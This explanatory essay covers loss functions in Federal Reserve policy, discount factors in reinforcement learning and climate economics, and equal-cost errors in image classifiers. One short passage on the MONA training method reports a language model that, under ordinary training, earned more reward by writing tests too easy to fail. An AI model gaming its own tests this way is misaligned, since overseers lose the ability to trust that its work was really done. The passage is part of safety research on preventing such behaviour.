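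They next tried a loss that rises roughly in a straight line when inflation is below target and exponentially when it is above. If x is the deviation from target, the loss is exp(γx) − γx − 1, where a larger γ makes it more lopsided. If the central bank aims for a deviation of m and the shock has variance s², the expected loss is exp(γm + γ²s²/2) − γm − 1. This is smallest when m = −γs²/2, so the bank aims below the target. With γ = 1 and a standard deviation of one percentage point, a bank with a 2% target would aim for 1.5%, as would a bank with a quadratic loss and a 1.5% target.

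Chadha and Schellekens conclude that quadratic loss may not be such a drastic assumption. A government that minds high inflation more than low inflation could set a lower target and have the central bank treat misses on either side equally. But the right target depends on how uncertain inflation is. If the standard deviation of inflation doubles from one percentage point to two, the target should fall from 1.5% to 0%, so the government would have to change it.

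They also considered uncertainty about how strongly interest rates affect inflation. William Brainard had shown in 1967 that this makes a central bank with a quadratic loss more cautious. Suppose inflation averages its target without any intervention, and a one-point rate rise lowers inflation by one point on average, with a variance of 0.5. The best response to a shock is then two thirds as large as it would be if the effect were certain. In their simulations, the lopsided loss again gave interest-rate paths similar to those of a quadratic with a lower target. They left their claim about the symmetric exponential loss unverified because they could not solve it under this kind of uncertainty, a 1999 example of the unmanageable results Theil had complained about.

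A year after his lecture, Blinder offered a partial defence of the quadratic, which Chadha and Schellekens quote. He argued that policymakers usually consider small changes, and that over a small range any convex loss is approximately quadratic. This argument requires a smooth curve, and it can fail near full employment. If a shortage of jobs counts as a loss and a surplus does not, the loss curves upwards on one side of full employment and is flat on the other, so no single parabola fits both sides, however small the range.

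The shape of the loss function also matters for rare disasters. The economist Lars Svensson compared how central banks with different loss functions would respond to an unlikely but extreme event. He found that a bank whose loss is quadratic up to a limit and constant beyond it would ignore the event completely, because a slightly better outcome would not reduce its loss once the event had put it on the flat part of the curve. Hennig and Kutlukaya thought such a limit was reasonable for restaurants because a manager can close a failed branch, an option that a central bank does not have with an economy.

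### What policymakers seem to want

Economists usually infer a central bank's preferences from its interest-rate decisions, but this requires a model of how the bank thinks the economy works. Shapiro and Wilson tried a more direct method. They measured how negative each speaker's language was in transcripts of the committee's private meetings from 2000 to 2011, and assumed that negativity was proportional to loss. They estimated how negativity varied with the staff's economic forecasts and with the stock market, allowing for some speakers being gloomier than others.

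The method can estimate an inflation target even if nobody has announced one. If the loss from inflation is (π − π*)², it expands to π² − 2π*π plus a constant. If the estimated coefficients are 1 on π² and −3 on π, negativity is lowest at 1.5% inflation, which is the implied target.

Their actual estimate was also about 1.5%, although most outside economists believed the Fed was aiming for 2%. The estimate changed little when they allowed for asymmetric preferences. Some committee members had stated a preferred target in meetings, and for both those who said 1.5% and those who said 2%, the target implied by their language was close to the one they had stated. In January 2012 the Fed announced an official target of 2%, and the minutes of later meetings also implied a 2% target.

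The results for the rest of the loss function fit the standard formula less well. How negative policymakers sounded depended strongly on output growth and recent stock-market returns, and much less on how far the economy was from full employment. Policymakers may care about growth and share prices directly, or treat them as signs of future unemployment. Shapiro and Wilson found some evidence for the direct interpretation, but people can sound gloomy about things they are not trying to control.

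Narayana Kocherlakota, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, inferred committee members' objectives from the economic projections they publish, which assume the interest rates each member considers appropriate. A policymaker with the standard quadratic loss and no earlier promise to keep wouldn't plan for inflation above target and unemployment below normal at the same time, since higher rates would bring both closer to target. Kocherlakota (2025), in *Asymmetries in federal reserve objectives*, concludes that a conventional quadratic loss describes members' objectives poorly, and that members see additional losses when inflation or unemployment is above its long-run goal and benefits when it is below. In an earlier column on this work, *The Asymmetric Federal Reserve Objective*, Kocherlakota (2023) judged that the Fed had been too hawkish under Ben Bernanke, too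 dovish under Janet Yellen, and both, at different times, under Jerome Powell.

A preference for low values need not change the shape of the loss. If x is the deviation from the goal and each point adds an extra loss of a, the total loss becomes x² + ax, which equals (x + a/2)² minus a constant. With a = 1, this is an ordinary quadratic centred half a point lower. For inflation, that would turn an official target of 2% into an effective target of 1.5%, the figure that Shapiro and Wilson found for an earlier period. So if the extra loss or gain is the same for every point, Kocherlakota's policymakers still have a quadratic loss, but with different targets from the official ones.

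Forecasts provide a third source of evidence. According to *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* (Capistrán Carmona, 2005), the Fed's inflation forecasts were systematically too low before Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979 and too high afterwards. Capistrán Carmona estimated the loss function that would make these forecasts rational. In his estimates, inflation above an implicit target produced a larger loss than inflation below it after Volcker took over, and a smaller one before. The bias may therefore have been deliberate, like the one Granger recommended, or forecasters may have been slow to notice that inflation had begun to behave differently.

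### "Shortfalls" and "deviations"

Kiley (2024), in *Monetary Policy, Employment Shortfalls, and the Natural Rate Hypothesis*, reports that from 2016 onwards the Fed staff's simulations for the committee included a loss function that penalised weak economic activity but not strong activity. In the earlier example, unemployment of 7.6% would still add 4 to the loss under this function, but unemployment of 3.6% would add nothing.

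One reason for the change was that the normal unemployment rate had proved hard to estimate. Kiley (2024) notes in a companion paper, *Monetary Policy Strategies to Foster Price Stability and a Strong Labor Market*, that the midpoint of committee members' main range of estimates fell from 5.6% in 2011 to 4.1% in 2019. Under the symmetric loss, unemployment of 4.1% adds 2.25 to the loss each quarter if the normal rate is 5.6% and nothing if it is 4.1%. A policymaker who relied on the older estimate would have raised interest rates to push up unemployment that was already at its normal rate.

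The other reason was that interest rates can't fall much below zero. In past recessions the Fed had typically cut the federal funds rate by five percentage points or more, which is impossible if the rate starts at 4%. The Fed then can't cut rates enough to stop inflation from falling, so inflation tends to average below its target. Several economists suggested that tolerating strong employment would offset this by pushing inflation up.

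In August 2020 the committee changed its official strategy. It had promised to reduce "deviations" of employment from its maximum level, and now promised to reduce "shortfalls". Brookings' *The Fed does listen* quotes Powell explaining at the time that "a robust job market can be sustained without causing an outbreak of inflation".

The committee removed the word "shortfalls" on 22 August 2025. In a speech that day, *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, Powell (2025) said the committee still believed it might not need to raise rates merely because employment was above an uncertain estimate of its maximum. But he said people had not always interpreted "shortfalls" as the committee intended, and that it had never meant to ignore a tight labour market or give up acting before inflation appeared. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy*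 (2025) says instead that employment may sometimes exceed current estimates of its maximum without necessarily threatening price stability. If the two goals conflict, the committee will take a "balanced approach" that considers how far each is from being met and how long each will take to meet. Employ America (2025), a research and advocacy group, had argued for keeping "shortfalls", which it credited with correcting earlier policy failures and contributing to the rapid recovery from the 2020 recession.

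Neither loss function expresses the view that Powell described. A policymaker minimizing the symmetric loss would ignore uncertainty about the normal unemployment rate, because of certainty equivalence. Under the shortfalls loss, unemployment below the normal rate adds nothing to the loss, even when that rate is known exactly. The committee wanted to be cautious about an unreliable estimate, which is different from thinking that unemployment can never be too low. The 2025 wording describes this caution more accurately, but it includes no weights for calculating an interest rate.

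### How a lopsided loss can backfire

Kiley shows that if a central bank acts on a loss function that penalizes employment shortfalls more heavily than excess vacancies, the shortfalls can be larger than under a symmetric loss. This can happen even if society does mind shortfalls more, and many people would agree that losing jobs is worse than having too many vacancies.

His model has a single period. Inflation equals expected inflation, plus an amount proportional to the output gap (how far output is above or below its sustainable level), plus a supply shock such as a change in the price of oil. People form their expectations before the shock, and the central bank sets policy after it.

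Suppose each point of the output gap adds a point to inflation, the inflation target is 2%, and the shock adds or subtracts one point with equal probability. Society's loss is the squared inflation gap, plus the squared output gap only when output is too low. The table compares a central bank that penalises high and low output equally with one that minimises society's loss.

| | Output gap after bad shock | Output gap after good shock | Inflation after bad shock | Inflation after good shock | Average inflation | Society's average loss |
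|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric bank | −0.50 | +0.50 | 2.50% | 1.50% | 2.00% | 0.375 |
| Shortfalls bank, while people expect 2% inflation | −0.50 | +1.00 | 2.50% | 2.00% | 2.25% | 0.250 |
| Shortfalls bank, after expectations adjust | −0.67 | +0.67 | 2.67% | 2.00% | 2.33% | 0.444 |

The symmetric bank spreads the effect of each shock across output and inflation. After a good shock, it lets inflation fall to 1.5% so that output doesn't rise too far. The shortfalls bank doesn't count high output as a loss, so it lets output rise until inflation is back at 2%. Both banks respond to a bad shock in the same way. Society is better off at first under the shortfalls bank, since the booms are bigger and the slumps are no worse.

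But inflation now averages 2.25% while people expect 2%. Once they notice, workers and firms build higher inflation into wages and prices, which leaves the bank with more inflation to fight after a bad shock and less room for a boom after a good one. Expectations keep rising until they match average inflation, at 2.33%, and the output gap must then average zero again. The booms are still larger than under the symmetric bank, so the slumps must be larger too, and society ends up worse off by its own measure.

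If the bank in this example keeps a weight of 1 on low output, society's loss is lowest, at 0.364, when the weight on high output is two thirds, not 1. In general, Kiley proves only that a bank should act on a somewhat more symmetric loss than society's, which extends Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 argument for appointing central bankers who care more about inflation than the public does. Kiley also shows that the shortfalls loss gives no reason to tolerate a boom caused by strong demand. Such a boom raises both output and inflation, so a bank that wants to keep inflation on target will offset it whether or not its loss penalizes high output.

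The argument's most important assumption is the natural rate hypothesis, which holds that monetary policy can't change the average level of output in the long run. If a strong labour market drew people into work who then stayed, or gave them lasting skills, a boom could raise the economy's sustainable output, and Kiley accepts that this might justify tolerating one. The argument also assumes that the bank decides afresh after each shock. A bank that could bind itself in advance would take into account its policy's effect on expectations, as Brayton and colleagues' optimal plan does. Finally, the simple model has no lower limit on interest rates, although that limit was one of the main reasons for considering the shortfalls loss.

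Kiley's companion paper includes the lower limit on interest rates and tests policies in the FRB/US model, where shocks have effects that last for years. Policies that responded to weak employment but not to strong employment made the economy more volatile, worsened shortfalls and produced too much inflation. They counteracted the limit, but by an amount unrelated to how serious the problem was. Promising to keep rates low for longer after a spell near zero worked better. Errors in estimating the normal level of employment slightly weakened the case for responding to employment.

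The inflation that followed the 2020 change is poor evidence for Kiley's mechanism. Inflation reached a 40-year high in economies around the world, and Powell says long-term inflation expectations stayed close to the Fed's target, whereas in Kiley's model rising expectations cause the damage. The committee also could not have learned about the mechanism from its staff's simulations of the shortfalls loss. According to Kiley, these simulations followed the economy along a single path without random shocks, so expectations never had to adjust to a central bank that treats good and bad shocks differently.

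## The discount factor in reinforcement learning and economics

The 0.99 per quarter in the Fed's formula is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a gain or loss for each step of delay. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the standard model of discounting in a five-page article in 1937. Fievet (2021) explains in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson's aim was to measure utility, the satisfaction that people get from their income, and that he used choices over time only as a means of doing so. With enough assumptions, an observer can work out how much extra income matters to people from how they spread their spending over time.

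Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity". He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of satisfactions, and he denied that the model had any connection with welfare. Economists still adopted it almost at once. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) attributes the model's success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, rather than to evidence that it was true.

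Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, gave the model a more formal basis by showing that a few simple postulates imply a preference for earlier satisfaction, at least for broad classes of consumption plans. Under one postulate, stationarity, someone who is indifferent between €1,000 today and €1,100 in a year must also be indifferent between €1,000 in five years and €1,100 in six. In a discounted sum, the relative weight of two dates then depends only on the gap between them, so each year of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor γ, and a delay of t years gives a weight of γᵗ.

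Under constant discounting, a person's preference between two dated payments does not reverse just because time passes. Suppose someone instead gives a payment t years away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.15t). This person takes €1,000 today over €1,100 in a year, which is worth only €957 to them. But they prefer €1,100 in six years (worth €579) to €1,000 in five (€571), and will reverse that choice when the five years are up.

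Another postulate rules out interactions between time periods, so whether someone prefers Italian or Thai food tonight can't depend on what they ate last night. Koopmans admitted he could not claim "a high degree of realism" for this postulate. The model also ignores the pattern of satisfaction over time, so a steady life and a turbulent one count as equally good if they have the same discounted total. Frederick and colleagues report that virtually every assumption of the model fails in at least some situations, and that people don't necessarily regard their departures from it as mistakes.

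### Why reinforcement learning discounts

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. Its usual objective is the discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward after t steps. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected return as large as possible.

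Some tasks have no natural end, such as managing a warehouse's stock or cooling a data centre. Without discounting, two policies could both earn infinite totals, even if one earned twice as much as the other at every step. With γ below 1 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

Discounting also simplifies the search for a good policy. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. If the action leads to state s′, then

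Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. (If chance affects what happens, the right-hand side is an average.) The same function Q appears on both sides. In an undiscounted problem with a deadline, the agent would need a different function for each number of steps remaining. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adopts the discounted version "for mathematical convenience" and to match common practice.

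An algorithm can start with any guess for Q, put it into the right-hand side and use the result as its next guess. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026) gives the textbook reason this works, that the operation is a contraction. Each round multiplies the largest error in the guess by γ or less. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to cut the error to a hundredth. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing the same reduction takes 459 rounds, and at γ = 1 there is no guarantee. A programmer who is short of computing time therefore has a reason to choose a lower γ, which makes the agent give less weight to later rewards.

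### How far ahead an agent looks

The table shows what several common-looking values of γ imply. The half-life is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight.

| Discount factor | Half-life in steps | Half-life at ten steps a second | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.7 seconds | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 7 seconds | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 69 seconds | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 12 minutes | 99% |

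At γ = 0.99, an agent prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 2 in 100 steps, which it values at 0.73 now. It would also accept a penalty of up to 2.7 in 100 steps for a reward of 1 now.

These preferences depend on the length of a step, which engineers usually choose for unrelated reasons. At γ = 0.99, a reward a minute away keeps 55% of its weight if a robot acts once a second, but only 0.24% if it acts ten times a second. To keep the robot's preferences the same at the faster rate, the engineer would have to replace γ with its tenth root, about 0.999. The Fed's 0.99 has a half-life of 17 years because each step is a quarter of a year.

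A natural interpretation of γ is the chance that the task continues for another step. An agent with γ = 0.99 acts as if each step had a 1% chance of being the last. Such a risk can be a good reason to discount. John Rae, writing about saving in 1834, thought that sailors and soldiers spent freely because their lives were uncertain. But at ten steps a second, γ = 0.99 would imply that the robot had an expected working life of ten seconds.

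### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team strategy game Dota 2 in April 2019, is a well-documented case of developers changing γ during training. The system chose an action every 0.133 seconds, and a 45-minute game took about 20,000 steps. In 2018, OpenAI said it had raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training an earlier version, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. It said the longest half-lives in two well-known papers on game-playing and robotic agents were 0.5 and 4.4 seconds.

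In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) measure foresight by the horizon, which is the length of a step divided by 1 − γ. They raised it from 60 to 840 seconds over the ten months of training.

A victory at the end of the game has about 4% of its full weight with the longer horizon, and less than a billionth of a billionth with the shorter one. An agent with the shorter horizon could still learn to play because the developers also rewarded intermediate successes, such as collecting resources. In effect, they had to specify what leads to winning, because the reward for winning was too heavily discounted to matter.

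To test the effect of γ, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons led to more wins against the starting agent, up to the longest they tried (6–12 minutes), though the gains diminished. A second system, trained from scratch in two months, never used a horizon longer than 360 seconds and still won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. They concluded that OpenAI Five's last increase in horizon, from 360 to 840 seconds, had not been important. The right horizon was therefore much shorter than the game.

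### The case for a γ that is too low

The main defence of a low γ is that an agent trained with a lower γ than the designer's can do better by the designer's standard. Predictions about distant rewards are unreliable when data is scarce, and a low γ stops the agent from relying on them. Nan Jiang and colleagues suggested this in 2015 for agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings.

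Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what the lower γ does in temporal-difference learning, a common method that adjusts each estimate of a state's value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the designer's discount factor is γₑ and the algorithm uses a smaller γ. Apart from a rescaling of the rewards and the learning rate, this is equivalent to using γₑ and adding a penalty of

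λV(s)², with λ = (γₑ − γ)/2γ,

where V(s) is the estimated value of state s. If γₑ is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, λ is 0.05. The squared penalty discourages large estimates, much as statisticians often penalise large coefficients to stop a model from fitting noise.

They tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated tasks in a four-by-four grid, judging the estimates at γₑ = 0.99. With little data, a lower γ gave clearly more accurate estimates. They also trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience, repeating each run with 20 random seeds. They judged these results by total undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps, a γ around 0.99 worked best, and with fewer steps lower values were generally better.

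This evidence supports using a low γ as a training setting, but not as a statement of what the designer wants. In the grid tasks, an ordinary penalty on the size of the model's parameters worked about as well without changing the designer's time preferences. With the robots, neither method was consistently better. A low γ also helped less when the data covered the states very unevenly, since the implied penalty is weaker for rarely visited states.

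### Tasks that never end

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik, Shariff and colleagues object to discounting in tasks that never end. By the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted return from any state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for every state. Large problems have too many states for this, so the agent uses a neural network or another approximation that can't represent every policy.

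Suppose a cleaning robot can represent only two policies. The first has a return of 10 starting from the kitchen and 2 starting from the hall, and the second has returns of 4 and 7. Neither is better from both rooms, so the definition doesn't determine which one the robot should learn, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each room.

Weighting states by where the robot starts gives too much importance to early states that it may never revisit. Naik and colleagues consider it more sensible to weight each state by how often the robot visits it under the policy. Under this weighting, a policy that earns an average of r̄ per step in the long run has a return of r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r̄/(1 − γ), so the policy with the highest average reward is best whatever the discount factor γ. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximising average reward directly.

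Common algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted return in each state, which may not earn the most reward per step. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two five-step options, one with a reward of 1 on the first step and the other with a reward of 2 on the last. The second option earns twice as much per step, but the agent chooses the first if 2γ⁴ is less than 1, which is true when the discount factor γ is below about 0.84.

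A high enough γ would solve this problem. For any task with finitely many states and actions, there is a threshold above which the policy that maximises discounted reward also maximises average reward. But the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know, and many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the case against discounting in such tasks and adds that discounted solutions are sensitive to where the agent starts.

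Using average reward also implicitly treats finite delays as unimportant. Over an infinite future, they have no effect on the average, so an agent that takes a year to reach its best routine scores as well as one that takes a minute. A warehouse owner with a five-year lease would probably prefer some discounting, because a one-year delay would use up a fifth of the lease.

### Preferences that no fixed γ can express

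Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the reasons for using a fixed discount factor have historically been practical. The paper gives an example of preferences that seem reasonable but that a fixed discount factor can't represent. A walker follows a cliff forever along a high, middle or low path, and can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100.

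The following values for the walker's other options reproduce his result. From the middle path, jumping down immediately is worth 80, and jumping after one more step is worth 70. From the high path, going down to the low path immediately is worth 70, and going down after one more step is worth 60. With a fixed γ, the reward for each step must therefore be 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path. The value of staying on a path forever is its step reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, this makes the middle path worth −20 and the high path −30, although the walker prefers the high path. The middle path is worth exactly 10 more whatever the value of γ.

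The values fit if γ is 0.875 on the middle path and 0.5 on the high one. Pitis uses seven axioms of rational choice to derive a discount factor that depends on the state and action. This factor can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run. *AdaGamma*, a method from May 2026, also lets the discount factor vary by state.

However, Pitis also proves that for any preferences that satisfy his axioms, some set of rewards with a fixed γ gives the best policy its correct value. In the cliff example, the fixed formula correctly ranks going down at once as the best option, but it misranks the inferior ones. This matters if the low path is closed or if the agent can't represent the best policy.

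In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that five axioms are necessary and sufficient for describing a goal by rewards and a discount factor that may vary from step to step. They checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean. Four of the axioms are the standard ones of expected utility. Under the fifth, putting the same step before two possible futures must multiply the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step. On the cliff, an extra step on the middle path shrinks a difference of 80 to 70, a factor of 7/8, while one on the high path shrinks a difference of 20 to 10, a factor of 1/2. A fixed γ requires the factor to be the same for every step.

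Some goals violate the more basic axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward cannot represent values that people can't compare or measure on a common scale. But *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that a designer who already knows the right action in every state can reward that action with +1 and penalise all others with −1. The agent then learns the same behaviour at any γ.

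### Short horizons for safety

A designer may also want an agent to be short-sighted, because an agent that plans over many steps can find ways to earn reward that its designers didn't intend and can't easily recognise. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It rewards each action for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer judges it to be, but not for its later consequences.

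In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it could earn more reward by writing tests that were too easy. MONA removes this incentive by deliberately using a short horizon, so that the reward for passing the tests doesn't affect how the model learns to write them. The overseer still has to look ahead, so the agent may miss a good plan whose value the overseer doesn't see.

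### Discounting the climate

Amit and colleagues advise engineers to try a range of discount factors and keep the one that works best. Climate economists can't do this, because nobody can wait a century for the results and the discount rate is part of the standard for judging those results. At 1% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as $37 today. At 5%, it counts as $0.76. A government using the lower rate would therefore spend almost fifty times as much to prevent the same damage.

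Economists have argued openly about the ethics of this number for a long time. In 1928 Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later. The formula that now bears his name separates that question from another reason to discount, which is that future people may be richer:

discount rate = δ + ηg.

Here δ is the discount rate for delay alone, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer.

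Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set δ at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, the discount rate was 1.4%. William Nordhaus preferred a rate closer to market returns. His values of 1.5% for δ, 2 for η and about 2% for growth give 5.5%. Damage of 100 a century from now counts as 25 today at Stern's rate and 0.47 at Nordhaus's. The differences in η and growth matter more than the difference in δ. Replacing only Stern's δ with Nordhaus's would reduce the 25 to 6.3, while replacing only η and growth would reduce it to 1.8.

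Nordhaus's side has a serious argument for discounting at market rates. A dollar invested at 5% grows to about $131 in a century, so if a climate project returns less than that, future people would be better off with the investment. But this assumes that someone will leave the money invested for them. Market rates also reflect the choices of people alive today, not of those who will suffer most of the damage.

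Some European governments use a discount rate that falls with the length of the delay, while American agencies have used constant rates. Uncertainty about the right rate is one reason to let it fall. If 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right, the average weight of damage a century away is 19%, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7%. Over ten years, the same calculation gives 2.8%. The lower rate dominates over long delays because the weight under the higher rate shrinks to almost nothing.

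## Image classifiers and chest X-rays: equal costs for unequal mistakes

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as dog breeds or lung diseases. The obvious way to judge it is to count its mistakes, but finding the classifier that makes the fewest is very hard, even for simple models. This is one reason researchers replaced the count with losses that are easier to minimize (Nock and Menon, 2020).

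Researchers call the replacements surrogate losses. Suppose a classifier gives each picture a score, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". The margin m is the score if the picture shows a cat and the negative of the score if it shows a dog, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Two popular surrogates are the logistic loss, log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the squared loss, (1 − m)².

| Margin | Mistakes counted | Logistic loss | Squared loss |
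|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (badly wrong) | 1 | 3.07 | 9 |
| −0.1 (narrowly wrong) | 1 | 1.07 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 (narrowly right) | 0 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 2 (clearly right) | 0 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 4 (very clearly right) | 0 | 0.03 | 9 |

Both surrogates are smooth and convex. Neither is ever smaller than the mistake count, so a classifier with a low average surrogate loss can't make many mistakes. But they also penalise answers in ways the mistake count doesn't. Under logistic loss, one mistake with a margin of −10 adds as much as 13 narrow ones, although each mistake gives the user one wrong label. Squared loss, unlike logistic loss, penalises a very clear correct answer as heavily as a bad mistake. Logistic loss is log loss in another form, and its version for many categories, cross-entropy, is now the usual training loss for classifiers.

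Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct category. If a model gives a photo of a Norwich terrier a 70% chance of being one, the loss is 0.36 whether the other 30% went to "Norfolk terrier" or to "toaster". An app that then displays the most probable label minimises the expected number of mistakes, which again treats all mistakes as equally bad. Treating them this way can therefore affect both which distinctions an imperfect model learns in training and which label the app shows users.

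### Google Photos

In 2015 the software engineer Jacky Alciné complained that Google Photos had labelled him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is unclear exactly how the error occurred, but he considers it "almost certain" that Google trained its classifier with a loss function that penalized every error equally. Mistaking a person for a gorilla would then have counted the same as mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier.

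*Book Review*, a post about Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, gives a different explanation: Google's training data contained too few Black people. The two explanations are compatible. A shortage of examples makes the error more likely, and a display rule that treats all mistakes as equally bad shows the wrong label whenever it is even slightly more probable than any other.

Google could hardly have written down the true costs, because a service with 2,000 labels has almost four million possible ways to mistake one label for another, each with its own cost. Russell suggests designing algorithms that treat the costs as uncertain, sometimes ask their designers which of two errors is worse, and leave some pictures unlabeled.

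Suppose the loss is 1,000 for labeling a person a gorilla, 1 for labeling a gorilla a person, and 0.5 for giving no label. If a picture shows a person with probability p and otherwise a gorilla, the label "gorilla" has an expected loss of 1,000p, which is lower than the loss for giving no label only if p is below 0.0005. Few classifiers can estimate such a small probability reliably, so with these losses an app should almost never use the label "gorilla".

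Google ended up with a similar policy. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, the company apologised and then stopped returning the label "gorilla", even for pictures of gorillas. This amounts to setting an infinite penalty for one confusion and leaving the other penalties unchanged. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch revealed that a Google service had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun", an error that removing the "gorilla" label could not prevent.

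### Do better classifiers make milder mistakes?

*Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto and colleagues, 2020) reports that over several years of progress, image classifiers made far fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes were about as severe as before. Equal costs would matter less if the absurd mistakes had disappeared first. The researchers used ImageNet, a standard test with photographs in 1,000 categories. The categories form a tree, in which two breeds of terrier share a small branch while a terrier and a toaster share only a very large one. The researchers measured the severity of a mistake by how far up the tree one has to go to find a branch that contains both the correct label and the predicted one. They also tried training losses that penalised distant confusions more heavily, which produced milder mistakes but more of them.

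*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) used human judgement instead of a tree to assess mistakes. Some apparent errors by the best models were debatable, such as labelling an unbaked bagel a bagel. But about 40% of the remaining mistakes were "major", meaning that most people would probably not have made them. The researchers collected 68 pictures on which several top models made major mistakes, as a test for later models. The 40% figure shows that highly accurate models still made major mistakes, but a single percentage can't show whether mistakes had become milder since 2020.

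A tree of categories is also an unreliable guide to harm. Humans and gorillas are close relatives in a biological tree, so a loss based on it would give the Google Photos error a small penalty. The label was offensive because racists have long used it as an insult, and no distance between species reflects that. Replacing equal penalties with ones that are easy to compute can introduce a different set of values that nobody chose.

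### How much a small group counts

Weighting every example equally raises a separate problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the training data gets only 5% of the weight in the average loss. Suppose a speech recogniser gets wrong 24% of requests from users with an uncommon accent, who make 5% of all requests, and 4% of everyone else's, for an average error rate of 5%. Cutting the majority's error rate by one percentage point would lower this average as much as cutting the minority's by 19 points. If engineers have to choose, using the average gives them a strong incentive to help the people for whom the system already works well.

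*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows that this imbalance can grow. Users who get poor service are more likely to leave, and those who leave supply no data for the next version of the model. In one simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and gained 1,000 new users each per round, and users left in proportion to the errors they experienced. At first, the classifier was about equally accurate for both groups. Random fluctuations then left one group slightly smaller, retraining favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data.

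Hashimoto and colleagues' simplest example is a service with a single setting. One group of users wants it at −1 and the other at +1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from the preferred value. When the groups are equal in size, minimising average loss puts the setting at 0, which is fair and gives everyone a loss of 1. If the group that prefers +1 grows to 55% of users, the setting that minimises average loss moves to 0.1. The average loss falls only from 1 to 0.99, but the larger group's loss is now 0.81 and the smaller group's is 1.21. If the share of users who stay is e to the power of minus the loss, 44% of the larger group stay and 30% of the smaller. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that under this assumption any small imbalance keeps growing, even if equal numbers of new users from both groups keep arriving.

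Absolute error gives a worse result in this example because the best setting is then the median, which equals the larger group's preference even if that group has only one extra member.

A company could instead minimise the loss of the worst-off group, but it often doesn't know who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore minimise the highest average loss under any reweighting of the data within a certain distance of the original weights. This gives extra weight to examples with high losses, whoever they come from. To protect a group with a share α of the data, the distance must be (1/α − 1)², which is 1 for a group that makes up half the data and 361 for one that makes up 5%. The method prevented the growing imbalance in examples where minimising the ordinary average failed to. In a text-autocomplete test with paid online workers, it also made minority users more satisfied.

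They compare their method to John Rawls's principle that a just society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Like that principle, the method gives no weight to improvements for people who are already better served, which some companies and users would reject. It also can't distinguish a neglected accent from a bad recording. The guarantee is tightest when losses differ much more between groups than within them. If a small group's losses overlap with everyone else's, much of the extra weight may therefore go to examples that are mislabelled or hopeless.

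### Predict first, then decide

The standard defence of cross-entropy is that a classifier can be trained without specifying how bad each error is. It should estimate probabilities as well as possible, and someone can take the severity of errors into account when making a decision. Cross-entropy suits the estimation step because it is a proper scoring rule. Russell accepts this defence for classifiers that only inform other parts of a system. He objects when the classifier's output is itself an action, such as posting a label on someone's photo.

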